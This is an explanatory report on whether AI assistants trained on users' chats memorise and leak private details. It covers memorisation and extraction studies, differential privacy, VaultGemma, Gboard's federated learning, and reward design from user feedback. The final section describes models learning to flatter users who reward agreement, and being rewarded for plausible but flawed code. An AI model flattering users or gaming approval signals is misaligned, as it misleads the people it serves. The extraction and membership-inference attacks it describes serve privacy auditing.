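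Suppose a redaction filter masks "Hana" in the woman's message but misses it in the assistant's reply. Training then teaches the model to supply the name from the surrounding details, the arrangement that produced the strongest memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test a faulty filter, but their results suggest that developers should mask a detail everywhere in a conversation or leave the conversation out. The results also affect the canary test in the rule for the imaginary writing assistant. If the invented telephone numbers appear in both the testers' messages and the replies, the model may pass simply because it learned to copy them from the messages.

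Exposure also depended on when canaries appeared in training and on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When the rate stayed constant, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 if they came in the last fifth. When the rate shrank during training, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. Exposure also varied with how often other canaries appeared. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 in a run where every canary appeared four times, but reached the ceiling in a run that also contained more frequent ones. A low score therefore applies only to one training run and one kind of secret, and the researchers warn against reading it as the risk for real private records.

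### The matched comparison

Exposure requires a list of equally plausible alternatives, which an ordinary sentence doesn't have. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test that works on ordinary text. It starts from the point that a model may produce its training text without having memorised it. When asked to repeat passages word for word, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, succeeded with 70.1 per cent of passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of passages from outside it.

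The tester first picks a candidate, which is a text the model may have memorised, and then N controls, which are texts of the same kind, source and length that the model can't have trained on. For Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues took candidates from entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ended, and controls from entries dated 2024.

The tester then gives the model the opening of each text and calculates the generation probability of the true continuation by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. Good prediction alone is much less likely to produce a long continuation than a short one. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token continuation has a generation probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and a 50-token continuation has one of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

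The candidate's score then becomes a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1).

If none of the 99 controls scores as high as the candidate, p = (1 + 0) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If four do, p = 0.05. If the model had not trained on the candidate, the candidate would be like any of the controls and equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first only one time in 100.

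Before looking at any scores, the tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, α. The threshold is the Kth highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down and N is the number of controls. The candidate must score strictly above it. With 99 controls and α = 0.01, K is 1, so the candidate must beat every control. With α = 0.05, it must beat the fifth highest. With α = 0.001, K is zero and no candidate can pass, so the tester needs at least 999 controls. The rate applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who runs 5,000 texts that the model never trained on at α = 0.01 should expect about 50 false alarms.

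Cooper and colleagues applied this to 5,000 candidates and 5,000 controls, using the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it always choose the most probable next token. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, which they set from the results on the controls, was 1.84 per cent. The model therefore reproduced 10-token endings it had never trained on about 24 per cent as often as endings from its training data, and a study without controls would have counted all 7.54 per cent as memorised. For 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the 0.04 came from a single control whose text turned out to be in the training data.

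Most personal details are short, so this result matters for user data. A short leak can still be convincing, however. Nobody can predict a stranger's telephone number from context, so if the controls are other people's numbers, nearly all of them will score very low and a memorised number will stand out. A short phrase such as "has a sister in hospital" gives much weaker evidence.

A model may still have memorised a candidate that fails the test, because a different prompt or a different way of choosing tokens might make the model produce it. The test limits false alarms but doesn't estimate how many memorised texts it misses, so a developer that ran it on user chats and found nothing could not conclude that the model had retained nothing from them.

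A text that passes the test may still never appear in practice. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a secret, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Some passages from novels that passed a similar comparison would take around 10²¹ attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison with its controls and also appears within a realistic number of attempts.

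### How the training method changes the rate

The main experiment on the kind of data users supply is *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method with a reward model described earlier. Code completion tools collect feedback constantly, because programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key and reject it by typing on. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, wanted to know at which stage of training such data might leak. They used Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone.

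They had a larger model write 6,554 short Python programs, mostly about encryption. In about half of the 2,992 programs that opened a file, they replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths that looked like personal data, such as "/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX", and labelled the result as the version users prefer. They used the 3,562 programs that didn't open a file to test whether the model memorised whole stretches of code.

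To test an example, they gave the model the example's opening and compared the output with the true continuation, treating a distance of up to 0.1 as a match. They counted the example as memorised only if a control model, trained without these programs, failed to produce the same continuation. They also dropped continuations shorter than 10 tokens and any that the model could have copied from the prompt.

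| How the examples entered training | Code examples memorised | Invented file paths memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the text | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | under 0.5% (both kinds together) | – |
| Direct preference learning | 18.2% and 19.5% | 0.6% |

Direct preference learning skips the reward model and adjusts the main model's weights directly from pairs or labels to make preferred text more probable than rejected text. Pappu and colleagues tested one version, Identity Preference Optimisation, on two other Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, it suggests that a developer who switches to this simpler method may lose much of the protection a reward model provides. The low figure for file paths doesn't fit that pattern, and the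 researchers don't explain it.

The gap between fine-tuning and reward modelling makes sense because the two methods give the main model different information. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in "MeganCollins", whereas a reward model passes on only a score. To learn the path from scores, the main model would first have to write it by chance. Scores can still teach habits, however. In one run with very loose settings, the model learned to answer every prompt with "#", which starts a comment in Python. This was probably because comments made up nearly half the lines in the highly scored examples.

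Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what a model had memorised during fine-tuning. In a separate run, the model memorised 319 code examples during fine-tuning, and between 43 and 47 per cent of them remained memorised after reinforcement learning. In their summary, the researchers call this a majority, which is slightly too strong for these examples. For file paths, the result depended on the strength of a penalty that developers commonly add to keep the model close to its starting point. The fine-tuned model reproduced 54.8 per cent of the paths. After reinforcement learning with a strong penalty, that rate did not change, but with the weakest penalty it fell to 12.6 per cent.

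Pappu and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to use sensitive user data in reward modelling at low risk. Their results held when they used a larger model, Gemini Pro, and sets of ordinary conversations. But they tested only the main model for leaks. The reward model had fitted its examples closely and gave the preferred and rejected ones very different scores, so a developer would still need to keep it private.

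### Recovering training data from open models

A year later, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In post-training, developers wrap each conversation in special markers that show who is speaking, and these markers usually don't occur in earlier training. Barbero and colleagues gave an open model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a user's question, often followed by an answer. They collected a million such outputs from OLMo 2 13B and searched for each one among the 939,000 examples its developers had used for fine-tuning.

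The researchers compared the texts character by character, a method called string matching, and found almost no copies. They then used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In one case, OLMo had reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed some of the incorrect multiple-choice options. String matching gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, while the embeddings gave 0.99. The researchers conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the recoverable data by at least a factor of ten. They also trained a smaller model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it came close to the model trained on the real examples in most benchmarks, though not in following instructions.

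They also found copies of training data used in reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-weight model trained on mathematics problems, wrote out some of its training questions word for word. Many of the questions became more probable under the model after reinforcement learning, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers could not explain why, since this training rewards correct answers and does not directly reward reproducing the question.

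The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Pappu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a particular example and checked whether it produced the rest nearly word for word. Barbero and colleagues checked whether any of a million outputs resembled any of nearly a million examples. Even a question with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of appearing. Barbero and colleagues' data also made repetition easier because it contained many versions of the same problems, and they found more memorisation where similar problems occurred in earlier training. Pappu and colleagues also found some memorisation of reinforcement-learning prompts, and the rate rose when they let the model move further from its starting point.

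Barbero and colleagues had no matched set of questions left out of training, so some of their close matches may occur because the model learned what such questions generally look like rather than memorised them. Their before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence because it follows the same questions through training.

A developer checking for leaks of personal data needs exact matching for names and numbers, and matching by meaning for life stories. "My sister Maria's scan has moved to 9 June" is close in meaning to the message about Hana, so comparing embeddings might flag it as a copy, although it contains neither Hana's name nor her date. If a model paraphrased the story of a nurse with twins who moved to the city last year, string matching would miss it, but a neighbour could still recognise her.

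### Reinforcement learning on harmless facts

Later training on unrelated material may also make memorised details easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used 200 email addresses from Enron emails that American regulators had released during an investigation of the energy company. They excluded every address that someone could derive from the person's name by a simple rule. They then used reinforcement learning to train three models on 1,052 factual questions, such as questions about the birthdays of little-known people. The questions contained no email addresses.

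Given several attempts per person, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the correct address for 15.5 per cent of the people (31) before this training and 37 per cent (74) after it. The rate rose from 5 to 13.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B and from 0.5 to 5 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The researchers also made up 100 employees with addresses that appear nowhere in the emails. No model produced any of those addresses, so the increases came from recall and not simply from more guessing.

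A developer could easily miss this change. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed steady in the training trajectory the researchers published for Qwen3-8B. Recall probably rose because the training rewarded the models for retrieving obscure facts, such as email addresses. The figures come from the point in training where recall was highest, so they show how large the effect can get rather than what a typical run would produce. The Enron emails have also circulated among researchers since 2004, and models may have trained on many copies. Models would usually memorise a detail from one person's chat less strongly.

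By contrast, Pappu and colleagues saw some memorised code disappear during reinforcement learning. The results probably differ because of the reward, along with the age and number of copies of the data. In a related study, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of benchmark questions to the later pre-training of small models and then applied clean post-training. Larger models memorised more after fine-tuning, whereas after reinforcement learning they turned the leaked questions into more general skill. Since later training can increase or reduce memorisation, developers should test for leaks after the last stage, even if they used people's chats only in an earlier one.

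### Penalising memorisation during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on text has the highest memorisation rates, so a defence would help most there. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what drives this memorisation, using student essays with marked personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with added patient identifiers. Models memorised more with smaller training sets, higher learning rates and longer training.

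Developers normally stop training when the model's error on held-out text is lowest. This prevents much of the memorisation, but it works worst for rare details. In one experiment, the correct answer to 20 of the 2,000 training examples was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The other 1,980 were examples of an ordinary task. The average error kept falling as long as the model improved at that task, so training continued and the model memorised the 20 numbers almost perfectly. A telephone number in a long chat can be memorised in the same way, because the developer decides when to stop based on the model's error on the rest of the text.

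The researchers measure memorisation by splitting the data into two random halves and training a target model on one and a reference model on the other. For each token, they subtract the logarithm of the reference's probability from the logarithm of the target's, and call the result the target reference advantage. If both models give a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is zero, because either half of the data was enough to learn it. If the target gives a digit of someone's number a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln(10), or about 2.3.

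TRAP adds a penalty to training wherever this advantage exceeds a threshold, usually zero. A weight of 0.5 halves the push to learn such a token further, and a weight of 1 cancels it. Nobody has to label the sensitive details beforehand. In the experiment with the 20 numbers, TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of a model without any fine-tuning, with almost no loss of performance on the ordinary task. Methods for preventing general overfitting barely helped. Training with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what one record can change, lowered memorisation about as much but lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

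Unlike differential privacy, TRAP gives no guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who know about it and adapt. The finished model also learns directly from only half the data. If a user mentions her address in 40 conversations and the developer splits conversations at random, the address will end up in both halves, so both models will learn it and the penalty will not apply. The developer would have to keep each person's conversations in the same half, and even that would not help with an address that her relatives also type.

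### What nobody outside the companies can measure

None of the recent experiments measured a commercial assistant trained on its users' real chats. They used invented records or public text, mostly with small or open models. Smart Compose is the exception among these studies, but it was a far simpler system, and Google researchers helped test it.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much of users' text a model memorises. A matched comparison needs text known or suspected to be in the training data and similar text that is not, and companies don't publish their users' conversations. Barbero and colleagues' method relies on controlling the markers around a conversation, but closed services insert those markers themselves. The researchers cite work suggesting that an attacker might imitate the markers, but they did not try it.

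A user could type a long random code into several chats and ask later versions of the assistant for it. If one of them produced the code in an account with no stored memory of it, that would be strong evidence of memorisation. If none did, the user would learn almost nothing, because the company might not have used those chats, a filter might have masked the code, or the prompt might have failed to elicit it.

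The experiments are also hard to extrapolate from. A large assistant trains on far more data than a few thousand test programs, which dilutes any one message. But people mention the same children, employers and illnesses in many chats, and repetition increases memorisation. It would help to know how companies use the chats, because in the experiment by Pappu and colleagues, fine-tuning on code examples led to about 20 times as much memorisation as using them to train a reward model. Users cannot tell which of these a company does from a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone".

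## Can training guarantee that no single user leaves a trace?

A memorisation test covers only the secrets and prompts that somebody tried. With differential privacy, developers instead alter the training procedure so that one unit of data can change the result only by a limited amount. They can prove this limit mathematically, and it holds for every prompt an attacker might try. How well it protects a user depends largely on the privacy unit, which is what the guarantee counts as one piece of data. If the unit is a single message, even a strong guarantee can give almost no protection to a person who sends many.

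### The definition

Suppose D is a set of training data that includes the message about Hana's scan, and D′ is the same set without it. Training involves random choices, so either set could produce many different models. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one unit and any set O of possible results,

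Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here Pr means probability, and M(D) is the model produced by training on D. O can be any outcome someone might worry about, such as "the model completes the sentence about Hana's scan with 3 May". The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the message can raise the probability of that outcome. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so ε = 0 allows no increase, ε = 1 allows a factor of 2.7, ε = 2 a factor of 7.4 and ε = 8 a factor of nearly 3,000. The number δ (delta) is a small extra probability added to that limit. Google's *Differential privacy semantics for ODP* advises setting δ far below one divided by the number of users. Otherwise, a system that published the chats of one randomly chosen user could satisfy the definition.

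*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that if an attacker could guess a secret with probability κ without the model, using the model can raise the chance of success to at most about e^ε × κ, plus δ. For a random four-digit code, κ is one in 10,000, so the limit is 0.07 per cent at ε = 2 but 30 per cent at ε = 8. For a random nine-digit number, the limit at ε = 8 is still only about three in a million.

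However, the definition does not rule out memorisation. Che and colleagues prove that counterfactual memorisation, the gap between models trained with and without a text, can reach tanh(ε/2) when δ is zero. That is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.76 at ε = 2.

The limit also holds whatever developers or attackers later do with the model, provided they don't use the protected data again. In the experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning on harmless facts made memorised email addresses easier to extract. After private training, such a later stage could not raise the risk to a protected message above the limit.

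### One step of private training

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change every weight to make that example more probable. The software then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly. An unusual message can have a very large gradient and so affect the average more than other messages do.

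DP-SGD limits this effect by clipping each message's gradient to a maximum length, C. For example, a model with only two weights might train on a batch of two messages with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), whose lengths are 5 and 0.5. If the developer sets C to 1, the software shrinks the first gradient to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged. The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 1.2).

The software then adds random noise to each number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. If the random draws are 0.5 and −0.3, the noisy sum is (1.4, 0.9). The software divides this sum by the expected batch size of two and uses the result, (0.7, 0.45), to update the weights. Without clipping and noise, the average would have been (1.65, 2.2).

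Since no message can move the sum by more than C, noise of a similar size makes it hard to tell whether any particular message was in the batch. The software adds noise only once per batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. Batch size is especially important for large models because every weight receives its own noise. With a billion weights and σ = 0.61, the noise has a length of about 19,000 × C. The clipped gradients of 1,000 examples add up to at most 1,000 × C, so the noise would be at least 19 times as large.

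Each training step reveals a little about the data, and a program called a privacy accountant adds up this privacy loss over the whole run. It calculates the total from the number of steps, the noise multiplier and the probability that a given example enters a batch. A low probability reduces the loss because an attacker can't know which steps used the example. The total doesn't depend on C because the noise grows in proportion to it. Developers usually choose ε and δ first, then use the accountant to calculate how much noise they need.

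The proof depends on details of the software. For example, if a program adjusted each gradient using an average over the batch before clipping, one person's message would affect everyone else's gradient, and the bound would fail. Zhao and colleagues also note that reported privacy budgets usually leave out the trial runs that developers use to choose their settings. DP-SGD limits only what the finished model reveals, and the company that runs the model still holds all the raw data.

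### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. No larger one appears to have followed by late 2026.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's Gemma 2 27B. They cut and packed this text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and trained for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

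The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
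| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers say that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair overall, though their privately trained model, VaultGemma, scores well below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge, where a model has to recall particular facts.

To test memorisation, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and compared its next 50 with the original. They found no exact copies and none within a 10 per cent edit distance, while every earlier Gemma model had produced some. If they had drawn the sample evenly from the whole training set, finding no copies in a million samples would still be compatible with a true rate of three in a million. The training set contained roughly 12.7 billion sequences,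 so the model could have memorised up to about 38,000 of them without the test finding one.

### An audit with repeated text

In their 2026 audit, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for memorisation where it was most likely. They used 100-token passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept only those whose first half always has the same continuation there, and excluded those with simple internal repetition. This left 14,460 passages.

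VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of the passages exactly, or about 1,100 of them. Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on similar data without differential privacy, completed 10.9 per cent. With five attempts per passage, the rates rose to 9.8 and 13.6 per cent.

This does not contradict the guarantee, which limits the effect of one sequence. If a passage occurs in five sequences, each can contribute a little, and the model can learn the whole passage from all five. Google's report explicitly counts repeated sequences as separate units. Google's own data preparation added some repetition, because it could include the same document up to seven times. In the announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) warned that the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences.

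The audit is better evidence that VaultGemma memorises repeated text than that private training reduced the rate by 30 per cent. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many weights, and larger models memorise more, so size may explain some of the difference. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7 per cent, but Meta trained it on different data. Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's training data and no matched passages from outside it, so some completions may be good predictions rather than memorised text. Prediction is an unlikely explanation for one example, in which VaultGemma supplied the second half of a long, random-looking code.

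The researchers also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as a request for the email address of someone with a common first name. In two cases they confirmed through a web search that the answer described a real person. They call this "not calibrated evidence of memorization". With common names and well-known employers, a model may produce a real combination by chance, and the researchers did not measure how often that happens.

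### Why the privacy unit decides what a user gets

The arithmetic that applies to repeated passages also applies to people. If a user contributes k sequences, the guarantee for all of them together has

ε(k) = k × ε and δ(k) = k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ.

This is called group privacy. For a user with ten sequences and VaultGemma's settings, ε grows to 10 × 2 = 20, and δ grows to 10 × e^18 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.07.

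| Sequences from one user | ε | Allowed factor, e^ε | δ | Limit on extracting a random four-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | none in practice |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.07 | none in practice |

The bound in the last row barely limits how much a user's data can affect what training produces. An outcome with a probability of one in 485 million without her data could become certain with it. A tighter calculation reduces δ to about 0.008 but leaves the factor of 485 million unchanged. Ten sequences are only about 7,500 words, which a regular user could easily exchange with an assistant in a week. These figures are upper limits, and the actual leak may be far smaller, but with a guarantee users should not have to rely on that.

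VaultGemma's developers had a reasonable excuse for their choice of privacy unit, because nobody can reliably sort web text by author. Chats, however, are linked to accounts, and Sinha and McKenna recommend user-level differential privacy where data clearly belongs to users. Under user-level privacy, the neighboring datasets D and D′ differ by everything one user contributed. If a company announced that it had trained an assistant on chats "with ε = 2", that would therefore mean little unless the company also stated the unit.

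Developers can get a user-level guarantee in two ways. The first is to cap the number of examples from each user and apply the group formula. With a cap of one, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains, the ordinary guarantee already covers the user, but the developer must discard the rest of that person's chats. The second is to combine all of a user's examples into one gradient and clip it, so that a person with 1,000 chats has no more influence than a person with one. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that sampling individual examples gives more useful models when users contribute few examples or computing power is limited, while sampling whole users works better when users contribute many examples and need strong protection.

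Even user-level differential privacy can fail to protect someone whom several users mention. If Hana's sister, brother and mother all mention her scan, they count as three users, and the guarantee for any one of them doesn't cover the fact they share. Hana has no guarantee of her own because she contributed no data.

### Gboard and training on phones

The largest published use of user-level differential privacy is in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, where small language models suggest the next word. Google trains these models by federated learning. In the original form of this method, each phone downloads the current model, calculates an update from what its owner has typed and sends back only the update. A server combines the updates from thousands of phones, uses the result to change the model and starts another round.

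Keeping text on the phone reduces what the company collects, but it does not itself prevent memorisation. The update is computed from the text to make the model more likely to produce that text. If a phone's owner often types a door code, the update teaches the model the code, just as training in a data centre would. Secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, hides who sent what, but the sum still teaches the model the code. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) notes that basic federated systems don't necessarily include differential privacy and give limited protection against a malicious provider.

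Google therefore clips the phones' updates and adds noise. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) reported that more than 30 Gboard models had user-level guarantees with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ε between 0.994 and 13.69. They follow the field's convention of calling ε = 1 strong and ε = 10 reasonable. The weakest guarantee, ε = 13.69, misses even the looser standard. It allows one user's data to multiply the probability of a training outcome by up to about 880,000, plus δ.

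The model for Portuguese in Brazil reached ε = 0.994. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round, compared with the usual 6,500 or so, and no phone could take part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. Such settings need a very large population. For the smaller population in Spain, Google lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42 by switching to a better way of adding noise, without using more phones per round.

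Users had to trust that Google's server added the noise. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) listed verifying this as an open challenge. Google has since put a new system into production, which *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes. Phones now encrypt the training data itself and upload it. Server hardware called a trusted execution environment can decrypt the data only to run programs that Google has listed in a public log. Before uploading, a phone checks that the log contains the permitted program. Outsiders can read the program's code to see whether it adds enough noise.

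The new system also made training more efficient. For a Japanese model, the old system took 38 days to collect data from 8.5 million devices, whereas the new one collected data from 17.8 million in about six. Because all the data is collected before training starts, the program can space out each device's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise it needs. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a new English model used a third of the old one's privacy budget, and people typed just as fast. Google measures this budget on a different scale from ε. By the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7.

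The raw text now leaves the phone, so the change shifts users' trust to hardware with known weaknesses, including leaks through side effects such as timing. So far Google has used the system only for small models. The largest has 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

### Private reinforcement learning and synthetic chats

Developers also train assistants with reinforcement learning, where the choice of unit is less obvious. When the private data is users' ratings, they can train the reward model with differential privacy. The protection for those ratings then extends to the main model, because the ratings affect it only through the reward model.

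This doesn't work when a program checks the answers and there is no reward model. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues published what they believe is the first method with a guarantee for this case. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and the program marks them right or wrong. If the software clipped each answer's gradient separately, removing one problem could change the sum by 8 × C. Their method instead combines the eight gradients into one and clips it once, so the change is at most C however many answers the model writes.

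The method, tested on a model with 1.5 billion weights at ε = 8 per problem, kept 85 per cent of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning on one mathematics benchmark and 90 per cent on another, but only 45 per cent on a test of common sense. These results are encouraging for tasks that mostly require the model to make better use of what it has already learned.

However, the guarantee covers a single problem, not the person who supplied it. The researchers set δ at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so for a person who supplied two problems, the group formula gives ε = 16 and δ of about 0.09. For three problems, δ exceeds 1, so the inequality would hold for any training procedure.

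Another option is private synthetic data. A developer fine-tunes one model on real chats with DP-SGD, uses it to generate invented chats, and trains the assistant on those by ordinary methods. The privacy guarantee carries over, so the developer can reuse the invented chats as often as it likes. The privacy unit matters just as much here, so developers need to cap each user's contribution before they train the generator. Synthetic data suits some tasks poorly. As Zhao and colleagues note, an invented mathematics problem comes without the verified answer that their training method needs.

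### What attacks on private models find

An attack can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, which helps catch faulty software and shows how conservative the proof is. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times. They then prompted four small models with the text that preceded each one.

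After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16 per cent of the details that had appeared five times and 95 per cent of those that had appeared 20 times. VaultGemma reproduced 46 per cent of those that had appeared 50 times, because its private pre-training does not protect data that a developer adds later by ordinary fine-tuning. Clipping without noise helped some models, but at 50 appearances it raised the rate for Gemma 3 1B from 62 to 83 per cent.

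With DP-SGD at ε = 5 for each example, the researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts. The proven guarantee is too weak to explain this, because under the group formula a detail that appears 50 times has ε = 250. One reason may be that some of the models learned little at all. On a task with three possible answers, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54 per cent to 32, no better than guessing. But Gemma 2 2B also leaked nothing, and it still scored 74 per cent, down from 87.

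Membership inference is a weaker kind of attack that only tests whether a text was in the training data. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) scored these attacks by how often they ranked a training text above one left out of training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. Without differential privacy, their strongest attack averaged 0.98 or more. With differential privacy at ε = 8, it still averaged 0.78 when the fine-tuning data resembled the model's pre-training data, and 0.73 when it did not.

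At ε = 0.1, the attack's average scores were 0.64 and 0.61. If the training texts are chosen at random, the guarantee should limit the average to about 0.55. Some of the attack's success therefore probably came from elsewhere, such as differences between the two sets of texts or a flaw in the software.

### The cost in accuracy and invented facts

Differential privacy can't distinguish a private fact from an obscure one, because both are rare in the training data. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that when privately trained models fail to learn a fact, they tend to make something up instead of leaving the fact out.

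Researchers asked models to write encyclopedia articles, split these into individual claims and had another model check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with about 50 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although its training ended before those Wikipedia articles existed. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, but the judges also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained models' articles.

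The likely cause is that noise flattens the model's predictions, moving probability from the correct next word to many others, some of them plausible and wrong. In a test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 900 times during training. That threshold applies to a very small dataset. VaultGemma learned passages at ε = 2 because its very large batches reduced the effect of the noise.

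Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to knowledge a model already had before private fine-tuning. This favours using differential privacy for chats in particular, because developers mostly want to learn from chats how people ask for things and which answers help, and these patterns recur across thousands of users. The model can get its facts from public text and doesn't need to learn the date of Hana's scan.

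## How do systems pick up unwanted behaviour from users, and how can developers prevent it?

Differential privacy hides what is specific to one user but lets a model learn what many users have in common. If thousands of people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them even when the developer adds enough noise to hide each person's ratings. To prevent this, developers need to control which behaviour the feedback rewards and test how the new model behaves.

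### How approval becomes a reward

Developers turn users' reactions into numbers before training a system on them. A thumbs-up might count as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1. A coding tool can record whether the programmer accepts its suggestion, and a chatbot company can count how often people come back.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published a simple version of this arithmetic for Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

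0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

That is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is lower. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted about a fifth less often.

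However, accepting a suggestion shows only that it looked right at the time. Code with a security hole gets the same 0.75 as sound code if the programmer accepts it. Tracking whether programmers keep the code helps somewhat, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how many suggested characters they accept and keep, as well as how often they accept suggestions. But programmers also keep flawed code if they don't notice the flaw.

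In conversation, what users approve of can differ even more from what benefits them. People like answers that agree with them, and they usually rate advice before they have lived with its consequences. They also can't see everything an assistant does, so they may not know that a booking failed in the background. Continued use is also an unclear sign of benefit, because people may return to an assistant because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it.

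Developers still have good reasons to learn from users. Ratings cost almost nothing and come from people's real tasks. OpenAI has pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Paid annotators may never see the same problems and can be wrong about what helps.

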